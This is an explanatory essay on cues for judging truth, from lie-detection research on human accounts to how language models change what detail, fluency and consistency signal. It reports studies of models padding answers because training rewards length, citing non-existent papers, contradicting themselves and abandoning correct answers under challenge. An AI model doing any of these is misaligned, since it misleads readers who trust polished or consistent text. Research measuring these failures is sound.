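| Verschuere and colleagues, study 9 | 382 | 66% | 59% (four cues) |
| Zickfeld and Elbæk, with a decision rule | 549 in total | 67% | 64% (four cues) |
| Zickfeld and Elbæk, without a rule | same study | 62% | 64% (four cues) |
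| Lob and colleagues, study 1 | 109 | 61% | 53% (any cue) |
| Lob and colleagues, study 2 | 88 | 72% | 57% (any cue) |
| Lob and colleagues, study 3 | 143 | 73% | 48% (any cue) |

Judges who used detail beat the usual 54% accuracy in every row. It is less clear that they need to ignore the other cues. In the replication, the advantage of using detail alone shrank from seven percentage points to three when judges had a decision rule (with a Bayes factor of only 1.23) and disappeared when they had none. Much of the benefit may come from directing people to what a speaker says and giving them a cutoff between truth and lie.

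Knowing which cues work seems to help much less on its own. Bogaard and colleagues found that participants who knew more about valid verbal cues gave true statements slightly higher credibility ratings (r = .14) but were no better at recognising false ones.

Even judges with the detail rule found other cues hard to ignore. In their second and third studies, Lob and colleagues used one set of videos in which gaze was uninformative and another in which it was misleading, because truth-tellers looked away and liars looked at the interviewer. In the second study, judges who followed the detail rule were right 84% of the time on the first set but only 60% on the misleading one, hardly better than unguided judges. In the third, their accuracy fell from 79% to 68% on the misleading set, still far above the 39% of unguided judges.

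### Problems with the detail rule

Length could explain many of these successes. In Lob and colleagues' set with uninformative gaze, true statements averaged 694 words and false ones 262. A word-counting program found more than three times as many perceptual and contextual details in the true statements, but per 100 words it found about 19 in the true statements and 16 in the false ones. A judge who simply favoured long answers might have done nearly as well, but none of the groups tried that rule. Each set contained only eight statements, so the high percentages may partly reflect the particular speakers.

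The referees' other objections appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* (2023). One referee wrote that a control group without instructions might not know any reliable cues, so its failure didn't show that using many cues is worse than using one. Verschuere and colleagues added the eighth and ninth studies in reply. Another referee pointed out that people who lie professionally can supply as much detail as they want, and that the method might suit conversations between individuals but not organised disinformation.

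More experiments can't easily answer the last objection, because the liars in these studies lied on instruction and had little to lose. Verschuere and colleagues accept that liars with more at stake would be more likely to add detail. Consistent with this, the difference in checkable details was smaller in studies that gave participants an incentive to appear credible. Verschuere and colleagues also limit their claim to accounts of past events by people who are able and willing to be specific.

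Liars can also borrow details from real experience. *The interaction of truthful and deceptive information* cites two studies in which 67% and 86% of liars based their story on something that had really happened to them. For example, a traveller who invents a theft at a café in Lisbon may have really sat there, and can describe the tram and the table from memory.

*The interaction of truthful and deceptive information* reports an experiment in which 144 students described two errands, one to a café and one to a bus stop, after doing both, one or neither. Their lies about one errand were more detailed when their account of the other was true than when it was false. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating, but it bears on the detail rule. Verschuere and colleagues' fourth study used transcripts about the same bus-stop errand, but only from speakers who had lied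 about both errands or told the truth about both. It left out the mixed accounts, which are probably harder to judge and more like everyday lies.

### How interviewers create differences

If liars and truth-tellers differ too little, an interviewer can try to make them differ more, for example by asking questions that a liar will not have prepared for. Vrij and colleagues (2009) interviewed pairs who had eaten lunch together and pairs who had invented the lunch. When asked what they did in the restaurant, lying pairs agreed as well as honest ones. When asked who finished eating first, or where they sat in relation to the front door, lying pairs contradicted each other more than honest pairs did, because each liar had to make up an answer on the spot instead of remembering it.

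Changing the format can have the same effect. In an experiment by Leins and colleagues (2012), people described the objects in a room twice, each time either in words or in a drawing. Liars were less consistent than truth-tellers overall, and the gap was widest when one report was in words and the other a drawing. However, unexpected questions and tasks have mostly produced small to medium differences between liars and truth-tellers.

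These methods are an important exception to the poor record of between-statement consistency. The students who compared mock suspects' two interviews side by side were right about 75% of the time. The interviews were designed to make it hard for liars to repeat a prepared story, and the liars' evasive answers gave readers a second cue.

Another method, strategic use of evidence, relies on the suspect not knowing what evidence the interviewer has. Suppose the insurer has a bank record that puts the traveller in a museum across the city at the time of the theft. If the clerk mentions the record first, a dishonest traveller can change the time of the theft to fit. If the clerk first asks for a full account of the afternoon, a dishonest traveller may contradict the record before learning of it. An honest traveller is more likely to mention the museum without prompting.

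Hartwig and colleagues (2005) tested this with a staged theft. Some participants stole a wallet from a briefcase in a video shop, and others only moved the briefcase while looking for a film, so both groups could have left fingerprints on the briefcase. Liars contradicted the evidence more than truth-tellers did when interviewers held it back until the end, but not when interviewers revealed it at the start. In a 2006 follow-up, 41 police trainees who had learned the method judged suspects with 85% accuracy, compared with 56% for 41 trainees who had not.

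In later versions, the interviewer reveals the evidence step by step, starting with a vague remark about having information and ending with something precise, such as video footage of the suspect entering the building. A liar who adjusts the story at each step contradicts earlier answers, so a conflict with the evidence becomes an inconsistency within the interview. Specific questions also help, because a liar who can tell the story freely can leave out the awkward parts.

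In the four meta-analyses, liars and truth-tellers differed most in statement-evidence consistency when interviewers revealed evidence late or gradually. The 75% in the table therefore depends partly on how interviewers used the evidence. It also depends on the evidence being correct, relevant and unknown to the liar. Comparing an honest person's account with a mistaken record would make that person look dishonest.

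Consistency between repeated tellings was already almost useless for spotting human liars under ordinary questioning, so language models cannot be what made it unreliable. Detail and agreement with evidence did help, so language models could have made them less useful. A judge who used detail well could expect to beat guessing by roughly 6 to 11 percentage points, and one who used agreement with evidence well could expect to beat it by about 25.

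## What changes when a language model writes the account?

A dishonest traveller has to work to make an insurance claim convincing. He must invent details, such as a tram or a camera strap, remember them when the insurer telephones, and avoid any that somebody could check. An honest traveller only has to remember what happened. A language model can write either traveller's claim in seconds, with as much detail as the user wants.

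### The cost argument

Economists use a theory that Michael Spence published in 1973 to explain how effort can carry information. In his model, employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but they can see a signal such as a degree. The signal is informative if less able people find it harder to obtain. Charging everyone the same fee for it would not be enough to make it informative.

Likewise, detail, polish and consistency help distinguish true accounts from false ones only if they are harder to supply for the false ones. When people wrote the accounts, detail met this condition to some extent. Whether a theft claim is true or false, a model that writes it on request has no memory of the theft and nothing to fear from an investigator.

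The philosopher P. D. Magnus (2025) makes a similar argument about style in *On trusting chatbots*. People who learn to talk like physicists usually pick up some physics on the way, but a chatbot can learn to talk like one without doing so. Magnus concludes that a chatbot's style is no indication that a reader can trust it.

The argument does not fully support that conclusion. A model might write more vaguely about subjects that its training data barely covered, in which case vagueness would still be a useful warning. The argument removes the main reason to expect a difference between true and false accounts, but only measurements can show that no difference remains.

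### What a reader should believe

Bayes' rule gives the size of the problem. After a reader notices a cue, their odds that the account is true are their earlier odds multiplied by the cue's likelihood ratio. The figures in the following examples are invented.

Suppose 95% of true accounts and 70% of false ones are free of contradiction. The likelihood ratio of finding no contradiction is then 95/70, or about 1.36. A reader who starts with a 50% belief that an account is true, which is odds of 1 to 1, should move to odds of 1.36 to 1, or about 58%, after finding no contradiction. Now suppose a model writes the accounts, and 95% of both kinds are free of contradiction. The ratio is now 1, so the reader should stay at 50%, but a reader who still applies the old ratio will move to 58%.

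| | Free of contradiction, if true | Free of contradiction, if false | Justified belief | Belief by habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write the accounts | 95% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| A model writes the accounts | 95% | 95% | 50% | 58% |

The example exaggerates how useful consistency was. With the first set of figures, someone who believed every consistent account and rejected the rest would be right 62.5% of the time, well above the 54% that within-statement consistency allowed with real human liars. Because this cue did little to help readers tell true accounts from false ones, the eight points of unjustified extra belief would mainly add to truth bias.

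As with human liars, finding a contradiction is much stronger evidence than finding none. Suppose 5% of a model's false answers and 1% of its true answers contain a contradiction. Finding one multiplies the odds of error by five, so a reader who thought the answer 50% likely to be wrong should now think it 83% likely. Finding none multiplies the odds of truth by 99/95, or about 1.04, which raises the probability that the answer is true from 50% to 51%. Among 100 true and 100 false answers, only six would contain a contradiction, and the reader would learn almost nothing about the other 194.

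How much a contradiction should lower our belief in an answer also depends on how often the model is right. If 90% of its answers are correct, an answer with a contradiction is still 64% likely to be correct, because correct answers are much more common than wrong ones. The contradiction is a good reason to check the answer but not a sufficient reason to reject it.

Magnus also argues, without the arithmetic, that a reader can reject a chatbot's answer because it is implausible, but that a plausible answer gives no matching reason for belief. For example, when he asked ChatGPT about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can reject this answer because the thesis's name shows that two of the three are wrong.

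### When agreement supports truth

Philosophers have studied a more general version of the question, which is whether coherence between statements makes them more likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), model statements as reports from witnesses. In their models, agreement raises the probability of a claim under two conditions:

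- Each witness is partly reliable, meaning more likely to report the claim if it is true than if it is false.
- The witnesses are independent. Once it is fixed whether the claim is true, one witness's report does not change the probability of another's.

Let p be the probability that a witness reports the claim if it is true, and q the probability that the witness reports it if it is false. When n independent witnesses all report it, the likelihood ratio is (p/q)ⁿ. If the witnesses are guessing, so that p equals q, the ratio is 1 however many agree, and their agreement is no evidence for the claim. If p is 80% and q is 20%, one report raises a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 80%, and a second independent report raises it to 94%.

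Without independence, the second report is worth less. Let ρ stand for the correlation between the witnesses' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The probability that both report the claim is p² + ρp(1 − p) if it is true and q² + ρq(1 − q) if it is false. With the same 80% and 20%, belief after two matching reports is:

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Belief after two matching reports |
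|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 0.7 | 83% |
| 0.95 | 80.5% |
| 1 | 80% |

Two answers from one model are closer to the bottom of this table than to the top. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) repeatedly asked models to pick the better of two responses and measured the correlation between errors in the repeated answers. On a set of deliberately tricky pairs, it was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models.

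Yang and colleagues also predicted the accuracy of a majority vote among repeated answers. Their predictions were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points when they assumed the answers were independent, and by 0.8 when they allowed for the correlation between them. Panels of different models also did worse than independence would imply, possibly because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. The models were judging which response was better, so the correlations may differ for ordinary factual questions.

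Bovens and Hartmann, and Olsson, also proved that even when witnesses are independent and partly reliable, no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of reports is the more probable one, other things being equal. Which set is more probable can depend on how reliable the witnesses are.

The sentences of a single account are even less like independent testimony. A liar chooses each one to fit the others. A model produces a similar fit without intent, because it predicts each word from the text so far. If its first sentence contains a false date, later text that fits the date is often more probable than text that contradicts it.

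### How training can reward length and polish

The cost argument is about what models can write, but training on human ratings affects what they tend to write. In a common version of this training, a program that predicts ratings gives each answer a score. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)).

In an invented example, raters compare two answers on a subject they don't know. They can't tell which answer is correct, but they pick the longer one 60% of the time. To match their choices, the program has to score the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and give no bonus for correctness. When developers then train the model towards high scores, it can gain 0.41 on any subject by writing more. On subjects where raters pick the correct answer 80% of the time, correctness would add ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39,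 and would usually outweigh length.

Singhal and colleagues (2024) found a strong effect of this kind in early experiments. When they replaced the predicted ratings with a reward for length alone, they reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary training on ratings had brought in their tests. The models they used are now old, and developers have since added corrections for length.

More recent work finds that this later stage of training still changes style. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave the same human-written openings to models before and after that stage, and kept only continuations about as long as the human original. Their most accurate program for detecting machine-written text flagged 98.5% of the continuations written after that stage and 9.2% of those written before it. A second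 program flagged 84.5% and 2.9%.

The recognisable style of chatbots therefore comes largely from the later training, not from learning to predict text in general. Anand and colleagues say the data for that training favour polished, structured answers that raters prefer. However, the later training also includes examples of good answers for the model to imitate, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of ratings. The experiment also held length fixed, so it cannot show whether training still makes answers longer.

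Some developers use a language model to rate answers, and these raters can also favour longer ones. Yang and colleagues measured this bias by adding the same irrelevant padding to answers. The bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models, so the padding still affected better raters, but less.

### Job applications

The best field evidence on the effort of writing comes from Freelancer.com, a website where workers apply for short online jobs with a price and a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024. They had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely it addressed the specific job. They also used click records to estimate how long each worker spent reading the advertisement and writing the proposal.

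Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer produced more tailored proposals, even when Galdin and Silbert compared proposals by the same worker. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a $25.67 price cut did. Among those hired, each extra point of tailoring was also associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating.

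In April 2023 the website introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Proposals from the tool averaged 11.88 points and 155 words, compared with 5.16 points and 89 words for all proposals before ChatGPT. The tool's proposals tended to score lower when people spent more time on them. In the data from March 2024 onwards, which include proposals written with and without the tool, tailoring no longer predicted a five-star job. The estimate was almost exactly zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about half a percentage point either side, so the smaller sample cannot explain the change.

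Employers at least partly noticed the change, and the value they placed on one standard deviation of tailoring fell to $14.85. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that readers judge text exactly as they did before. But $14.85 is still a lot for a feature that no longer predicted good work. Employers may have been slow to adjust, or they may have valued tailored proposals for reasons that ratings do not capture.

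Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carry no information about ability and employers know this. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and describe a complete loss of this information.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examined the same writing tool using 5 million proposals from 2023 and a simpler measure of tailoring, the keyword overlap between proposal and advertisement. Workers who had written the least tailored proposals gained most from the tool. After its launch, the correlation between tailoring and being contacted by the employer fell by 52%, and it fell more among employers who had recently hired. The correlation between a worker's reputation on the website and being contacted rose by 22%.

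The fall also affected proposals that workers had written without the tool. Employers could not tell these from the others, so workers who had put in the effort themselves lost much of the benefit. It may be sensible for employers to rely on reputation instead, but this favours established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion, though they followed the market for only five months after the launch. Both studies use data from the same website, so neither independently confirms the other.

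### Scientific papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found a similar loss in science, and even a reversal. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers that scientists post online before a journal has accepted them) from three archives. A program compared each abstract's vocabulary with samples written by humans and by machines to estimate whether the authors had used a language model.

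One study of preprints posted from 2023 onwards measured the complexity of the writing by the length of sentences and words. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference by June 2024 among preprints without signs of a language model, but with a lower chance among those with such signs. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine learning conference. Unlike publication by June 2024, these scores did not depend on how long a journal took to decide.

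A reader who still treats complex writing as a good sign will now tend to prefer the weaker papers. But the program probably misses authors who edit a model's text heavily, so the papers it flags may come disproportionately from careless authors, whose work would have been weaker anyway. Scientists also chose whether to use a model, so the comparison cannot show that using one caused the reversal.

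Complexity is also nearly the opposite of what psychologists call fluency, but like a tailored job proposal, it used to take skill and time. The two cases support the general argument about effort, but in both, people used a model to present their own work. Neither study measured whether a model's wrong answers are as polished as its right ones.

### Contradictions within one text

The Bayesian examples assumed that model text contains almost no contradictions, which seems about right for short texts. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had models write 2,000 stories each, with a target of 8,000 to 10,000 words, and used another model to find inconsistencies and quote the conflicting passages. GPT-5 made 0.09 errors per story, or about one error in every eleven stories, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.37. Both models' stories averaged about 9,000 words. Most of the errors concerned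 facts and timelines, such as a change in a character's name.

Errors rose roughly in proportion to length. At the same rate, GPT-5 would make one error in about every 300 ordinary answers of 300 words, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 one in about every 64. These estimates are rough because invented stories have no facts outside the text to get wrong, the checking model may have missed some errors, and a few of the categories, such as shifts in tone, are not contradictions. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

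Short tests can understate how often models contradict themselves in long texts. In *When Stories Evolve* (2026), models narrated events in a simulated world one step at a time. Of the contradictions in the first 20 steps of the most advanced models' stories, 56% appeared after step 10. A reader is therefore more likely to find a contradiction in a model's long report than in a single paragraph, if they can remember what the report said many pages earlier.

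### Contradictions between answers

A reader can also ask the same question again. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models each of 175 questions 20 times, choosing questions for which neither ambiguity nor indifference could easily explain conflicting answers. They counted two answers as incompatible if nobody could sincerely endorse both. Standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic kept to one position in all 20 answers on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

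Even when a model's answers conflict, a user may not notice. If 19 of the 20 answers agree and one conflicts, a user who draws two at random will see the conflict only one time in ten. Additional training on a narrow task made answers much less consistent. When Graham and colleagues asked one such model, trained to write insecure code, to describe itself, its 20 answers gave five incompatible identities.

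Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, put 270 real users' questions about digital security to five models, ten times each. By their measure, the three commercial models answered 92% to 97% of the questions consistently. Some of the inconsistent answers looked good individually. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote to one user that the web protocol HTTPS guarantees both encryption and a check on the site's domain, and to another that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality.

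Consistency is lower in other settings:

- In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), repeated runs gave different answers to between 13% and 21% of the multiple-choice questions in a test of social bias. The rate was about six points higher when the models could search the web.
- In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), eight models answered questions about nuclear crises five times each. All five answers matched on 43% of the prompts. On 11%, the same model recommended both no escalation and the use of nuclear weapons.
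- Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 to summarise the main themes in 1,000 customer comments. On their scale, where 0 means that two runs found the same themes and 1 means that they had none in common, the average was 0.765. For two lists of five themes, that is only slightly more than one match.

These tasks leave more room for judgement, and two different lists of themes can both be reasonable, but they still make it hard to call models uniformly consistent. Consistency also varies between models. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models predicted people's survey answers ten times. Agreement between runs, where 1 is perfect, was about 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 0.60 to 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini.

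Language models change their answers more often when challenged than when simply asked again. In *Who Flips?* (2026), models changed their answer about half the time on average after reading a counterargument, and the rates for the most and least changeable models differed by 80 percentage points. A model may give up a correct answer, so a change does not necessarily mean that the first answer was wrong.

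A reader who sees only one answer sees none of these conflicts, so the model can seem more consistent than it is. Comparing several answers may still help, because disagreement between them can be a sign of error. Agreement is harder to interpret because, as Bagal and colleagues point out, a system can repeat the same wrong answer. In Kim and colleagues' study, Llama 4 was the most consistent of the five models, with consistent answers on 97.4% of the questions, but its answers met the standard for "good" on only 47%. GPT-5.5 was consistent on 97.0% and met that standard on 98%.

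## Are people more likely to accept wrong model answers that are long, fluent and consistent?

People are less likely to accept a model's answer when it contradicts itself, but most may still accept it. The main evidence comes from two studies in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), which is separate from the study of security questions described earlier. Other researchers have studied length, fluency and tone. So far, the evidence that these cues make people believe a model's answers more in general is much stronger than the evidence that they make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

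### Contradictions

In the first study, 16 people thought aloud while they used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of their 48 attempts, and in 9 of those 13 the participant ended up giving the same wrong answer. Participants were about as confident when they agreed with a wrong answer (6.15 on a seven-point scale) as when they agreed with a correct one (5.97).

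Some participants became more cautious when ChatGPT contradicted itself. One asked whether Tesla launched its first car before or after Dropbox was founded, and ChatGPT gave the car's launch year as 2008 and later as 2006. Dropbox was founded in 2007, so the answer depended on which year was right. The participant went through three more rounds of questions and got the right answer. Some participants also grew more confident after ChatGPT gave the same answer several times, although a model can easily repeat an error.

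The second study was an experiment with 308 American adults. Participants answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and saw a prepared response to each question from a fictional model called Theta. Theta was wrong half the time, but the researchers did not tell participants this. Half the responses included an explanation supporting the answer, and half included links to three sources.

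GPT-4o wrote the explanations. For each of 12 questions, the researchers asked it why the correct answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. None of the explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction, but three of those for wrong answers did:

- One put more than two-thirds of South America's people in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.
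- One named skin as containing a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.
- One named the platypus as the only mammal that does not give birth to live young, then mentioned that echidnas don't either.

On questions with two possible answers, participants agreed with Theta's wrong answer 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. They rated the contradictory explanations as slightly weaker justifications, at 5.13 out of 7 compared with 5.59 for the consistent ones.

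Participants agreed with a wrong answer about 73% of the time when it came with no explanation. A consistent explanation raised agreement by about ten percentage points. With a contradictory explanation, agreement was three or four points lower than with none. Kim and colleagues describe this as less overreliance (accepting a model's answer when it is wrong), but the difference is small enough to be chance.

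### How far the result on contradictions goes

The contradictions appeared in the explanations for three particular questions and were not randomly assigned, so people may have found the wrong answers to those questions less tempting anyway. The analysis could not rule this out because it compared averages across all the responses of each kind. A better test would compare the same explanation with and without its contradiction.

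Instructing GPT-4o to argue for the wrong answer may also have produced contradictions. It may well have had the right population figures for South America and included them in its explanation. A model that gets the answer wrong because it has the wrong figures is less likely to contradict itself. However, the researchers report that the explanations resembled those GPT-4o gave when they simply asked it the question.

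The high rates of agreement are partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers tested 32 questions on 50 people and kept 12 that fewer than half answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants already thought. When Theta gave neither an explanation nor sources, participants agreed with 78.2% of its wrong answers and 67.2% of its correct ones. People probably accept fewer wrong answers on questions they know something about.

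Even so, 69.7% is a lot of agreement with answers that contradict themselves in under 180 words. Noticing the contradictions required no specialist knowledge, and the researchers expected most people to be able to do it. Nineteen participants wrote afterwards that they had disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself. The others may have missed the contradictions, or noticed them without thinking they mattered.

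All three contradictory answers in this material were wrong. A reader who rejected them and accepted the other 21 would have judged 15 of the 24 answers correctly (62.5%), which is better than participants did. That reader would still have accepted nine wrong answers, because finding no contradiction is only weak evidence that an answer is right.

Si and colleagues, whom Kim and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment where people used a model's explanations to check facts. Explanations led people to rely on the model more, including when it was wrong, and contradictions reduced this reliance. The experiment had only 16 participants in each condition, so it adds modest support.

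### Explanations

The effect of having an explanation at all is easier to interpret, because the researchers assigned explanations at random. The table shows how often participants agreed with Theta. The last column shows participants' average accuracy across Theta's correct and wrong answers, which were equally common.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was correct | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
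|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without sources, an explanation raised agreement with correct answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by almost 5. People became more willing to believe Theta, but there is no sign that they became worse at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones, and their overall accuracy rose a little. The explanations did little to help them tell the two apart, since they rated explanations for correct answers 5.52 and explanations for wrong answers 5.51 on the seven-point scale.

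Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65.3% of participants wanted to ask one if they saw only the answer, compared with 27.6% if they also saw an explanation. With an explanation, participants' confidence in their own final answer rose from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7. A wrong answer with a good explanation is therefore harder to correct, because the reader is less likely to keep asking questions.

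Whether it is bad for readers to believe a model more depends on how often the model is right. Suppose the percentages in the table also held for a model that was right 90% of the time. Readers would then be right about 72% of the time with an explanation and 63% without one. The explanations would help overall, even though readers would catch only 17 of every 100 wrong answers instead of 22. (People would probably trust a model more if they knew it was usually right, so these are illustrations and not forecasts.)

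Overreliance can therefore increase even as readers' decisions improve on average. That may be acceptable for trivia, where one mistake matters about as much as another, but it is harder to accept when the remaining errors are the serious ones, such as a wrong dose in an otherwise reliable set of medical answers.

### Sources

Sources, by contrast, helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. When answers came without an explanation, links raised agreement with correct answers by about 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. A change in people's general trust could not have produced this, because it would have moved both in the same direction.

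Most participants (189 of 308) opened no links in any of the four tasks that offered them, and 45 opened at least one in all four. When Theta was wrong, participants gave the correct answer only 37.0% of the time even if they had opened a link, compared with 24.2% if they had left the links unopened and 19.5% if there were no links. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be because more careful people were more likely to open links.

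Links can make an answer more convincing even when nobody opens them. Some participants wrote that sources made Theta's answers more credible, and 29 wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave none. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised participants' confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43. All the links in the experiment were real and relevant, and mostly accurate, but a reader who trusted an answer because it had links was relying on something that a less careful system could imitate.

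Some chatbot reference lists don't deserve this trust. Machine Learning for Science (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked several chatbots health questions and requested ten scientific references from each. None of the 25 attempts produced a fully accurate list, and the median completeness score was 40%. The errors included wrong authors, broken links and papers that did not exist. Performance will differ between chatbots and improve over time, but readers can't tell whether references are real by counting them.

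### Length

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* varied whether an explanation was present. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied the explanation's length. Its participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and GPT-4o-mini answered trivia questions. All three models are now old.

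In their first experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations. In their second, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths. The researchers set no limit for the long ones, which had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. They asked for as few words as possible for the short ones, which had a median of 24 to 34. The briefest responses gave only the answer and a level of confidence, in about nine words.

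Longer explanations made people more confident that the model was right, although the extra text did not make the answers any more likely to be correct. The evidence for this effect was strong, with a Bayes factor of 25 for the difference between long and short explanations and over 100 for the difference between short explanations and nine-word responses.

The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that someone gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word responses. The Bayes factor was 0.23, meaning the data were about four times as likely if length made no difference to discrimination. Longer explanations therefore increased people's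 belief in the answers without helping them tell right from wrong, and probably without making them worse at it.

That last finding applies to readers who compare explanations of similar length, because the researchers calculated AUC separately for each length. When someone compares a long wrong answer with a short correct one, the extra length also raises their confidence in the wrong answer. A model's answers vary in length in daily use, so the AUC figures could understate how much length misleads people.

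As with human accounts, the longer explanations also contained more detail, so length alone may not be the cause. Goldberg and colleagues (2023), cited by Steyvers and colleagues, came closer to isolating length by studying peer reviews, the reports that scientists write on each other's papers. Readers considered longer reviews more persuasive and informative even when they contained no more information. People wrote those reviews, but there is no obvious reason why padding from a model would affect readers differently.

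### What the model's explanation leaves out

Steyvers and colleagues found that language models' ordinary explanations conveyed little of the available information about whether an answer was correct. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer before it writes one down, and these internal probabilities separated correct from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the explanations separated them less well, with an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60.

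If ratings of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves with the same spread, AUC converts to d′, the measure of discrimination used earlier for lie detection. Readers' AUC of about 0.59 then becomes a d′ of about 0.3, and the models' AUC of 0.75 becomes about 0.95. The average person judging lies scored about 0.2. By this rough comparison, people are about as bad at judging a model's answers from its explanations as at judging whether a stranger is lying.

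They were also overconfident. For GPT-3.5, people's estimates differed from the true rate of correct answers by about 29 percentage points on average. Part of this gap comes from the choice of questions. The researchers balanced them across the models' levels of confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Someone with a reasonable idea of how well a model usually did could still have overestimated it here. But the choice of questions can't explain why people had so much trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

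Knowing the subject did not clearly help. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% had an AUC of 0.600 with GPT-3.5, compared with 0.579 for the rest, and the data did not support a real difference. This is weak evidence about specialists, because few of these participants were experts and some may have overestimated their knowledge.

### Stated uncertainty

The second experiment also varied how sure the model sounded, by starting its explanations with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". This had a strong effect for all three models, with a Bayes factor above 100 at each step from less to more certain. People pay attention to how sure a model sounds, which helps them only if it sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong.

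In the experiment, the certainty expressed in an explanation did not depend on the model's internal confidence, because each question appeared with all three levels of certainty across participants. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated the effect of matching the two by keeping only the ratings where the wording fit the model's internal confidence. For all three models, these ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than ratings of the ordinary explanations did, and people's estimates were closer to the true rates. Because the simulation reused existing ratings, it does not show how people would react to such a system over weeks of use.

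Honest wording helped participants tell right model answers from wrong ones, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could see that the model was probably wrong but did not know what was right. In 82% of cases they gave the model's answer anyway. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. For readers like these, looking up a doubtful answer or leaving the question open is more useful than guessing again.

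### Fluency

Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports research by the university's communication scientists in which users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. A fair test of fluency would put the same correct and wrong content into both polished and clumsy prose, and this result covers only two of those four combinations.

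This result suggests that good style can make up for errors, but it does not show that good style hides them. In a hypothetical example, users rate a curt chatbot 5 when it is correct and 4 when it is wrong, and a fluent one 6 when it is correct and 5 when it is wrong. The fluent, wrong chatbot ties with the curt, correct one, as in the Radboud research. But users still rate correct answers one point higher than wrong ones in either style, so fluency has not affected how well they tell the two apart. The same tie would occur if the fluent chatbot scored 5 whether it was right or wrong, but then fluency would have hidden its errors completely.

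A chatbot's rating is also only a loose measure of whether people believe a particular claim it makes. People may like an eloquent chatbot while doubting some of what it tells them. The studies by Kim and colleagues and Steyvers and colleagues are better evidence of belief, because participants had to commit to an answer or a probability.

In *Plausibility as Failure*, evaluators rated answers from several anonymised models over three rounds. They often conflated criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted wrong answers that were well written and had plausible citations.

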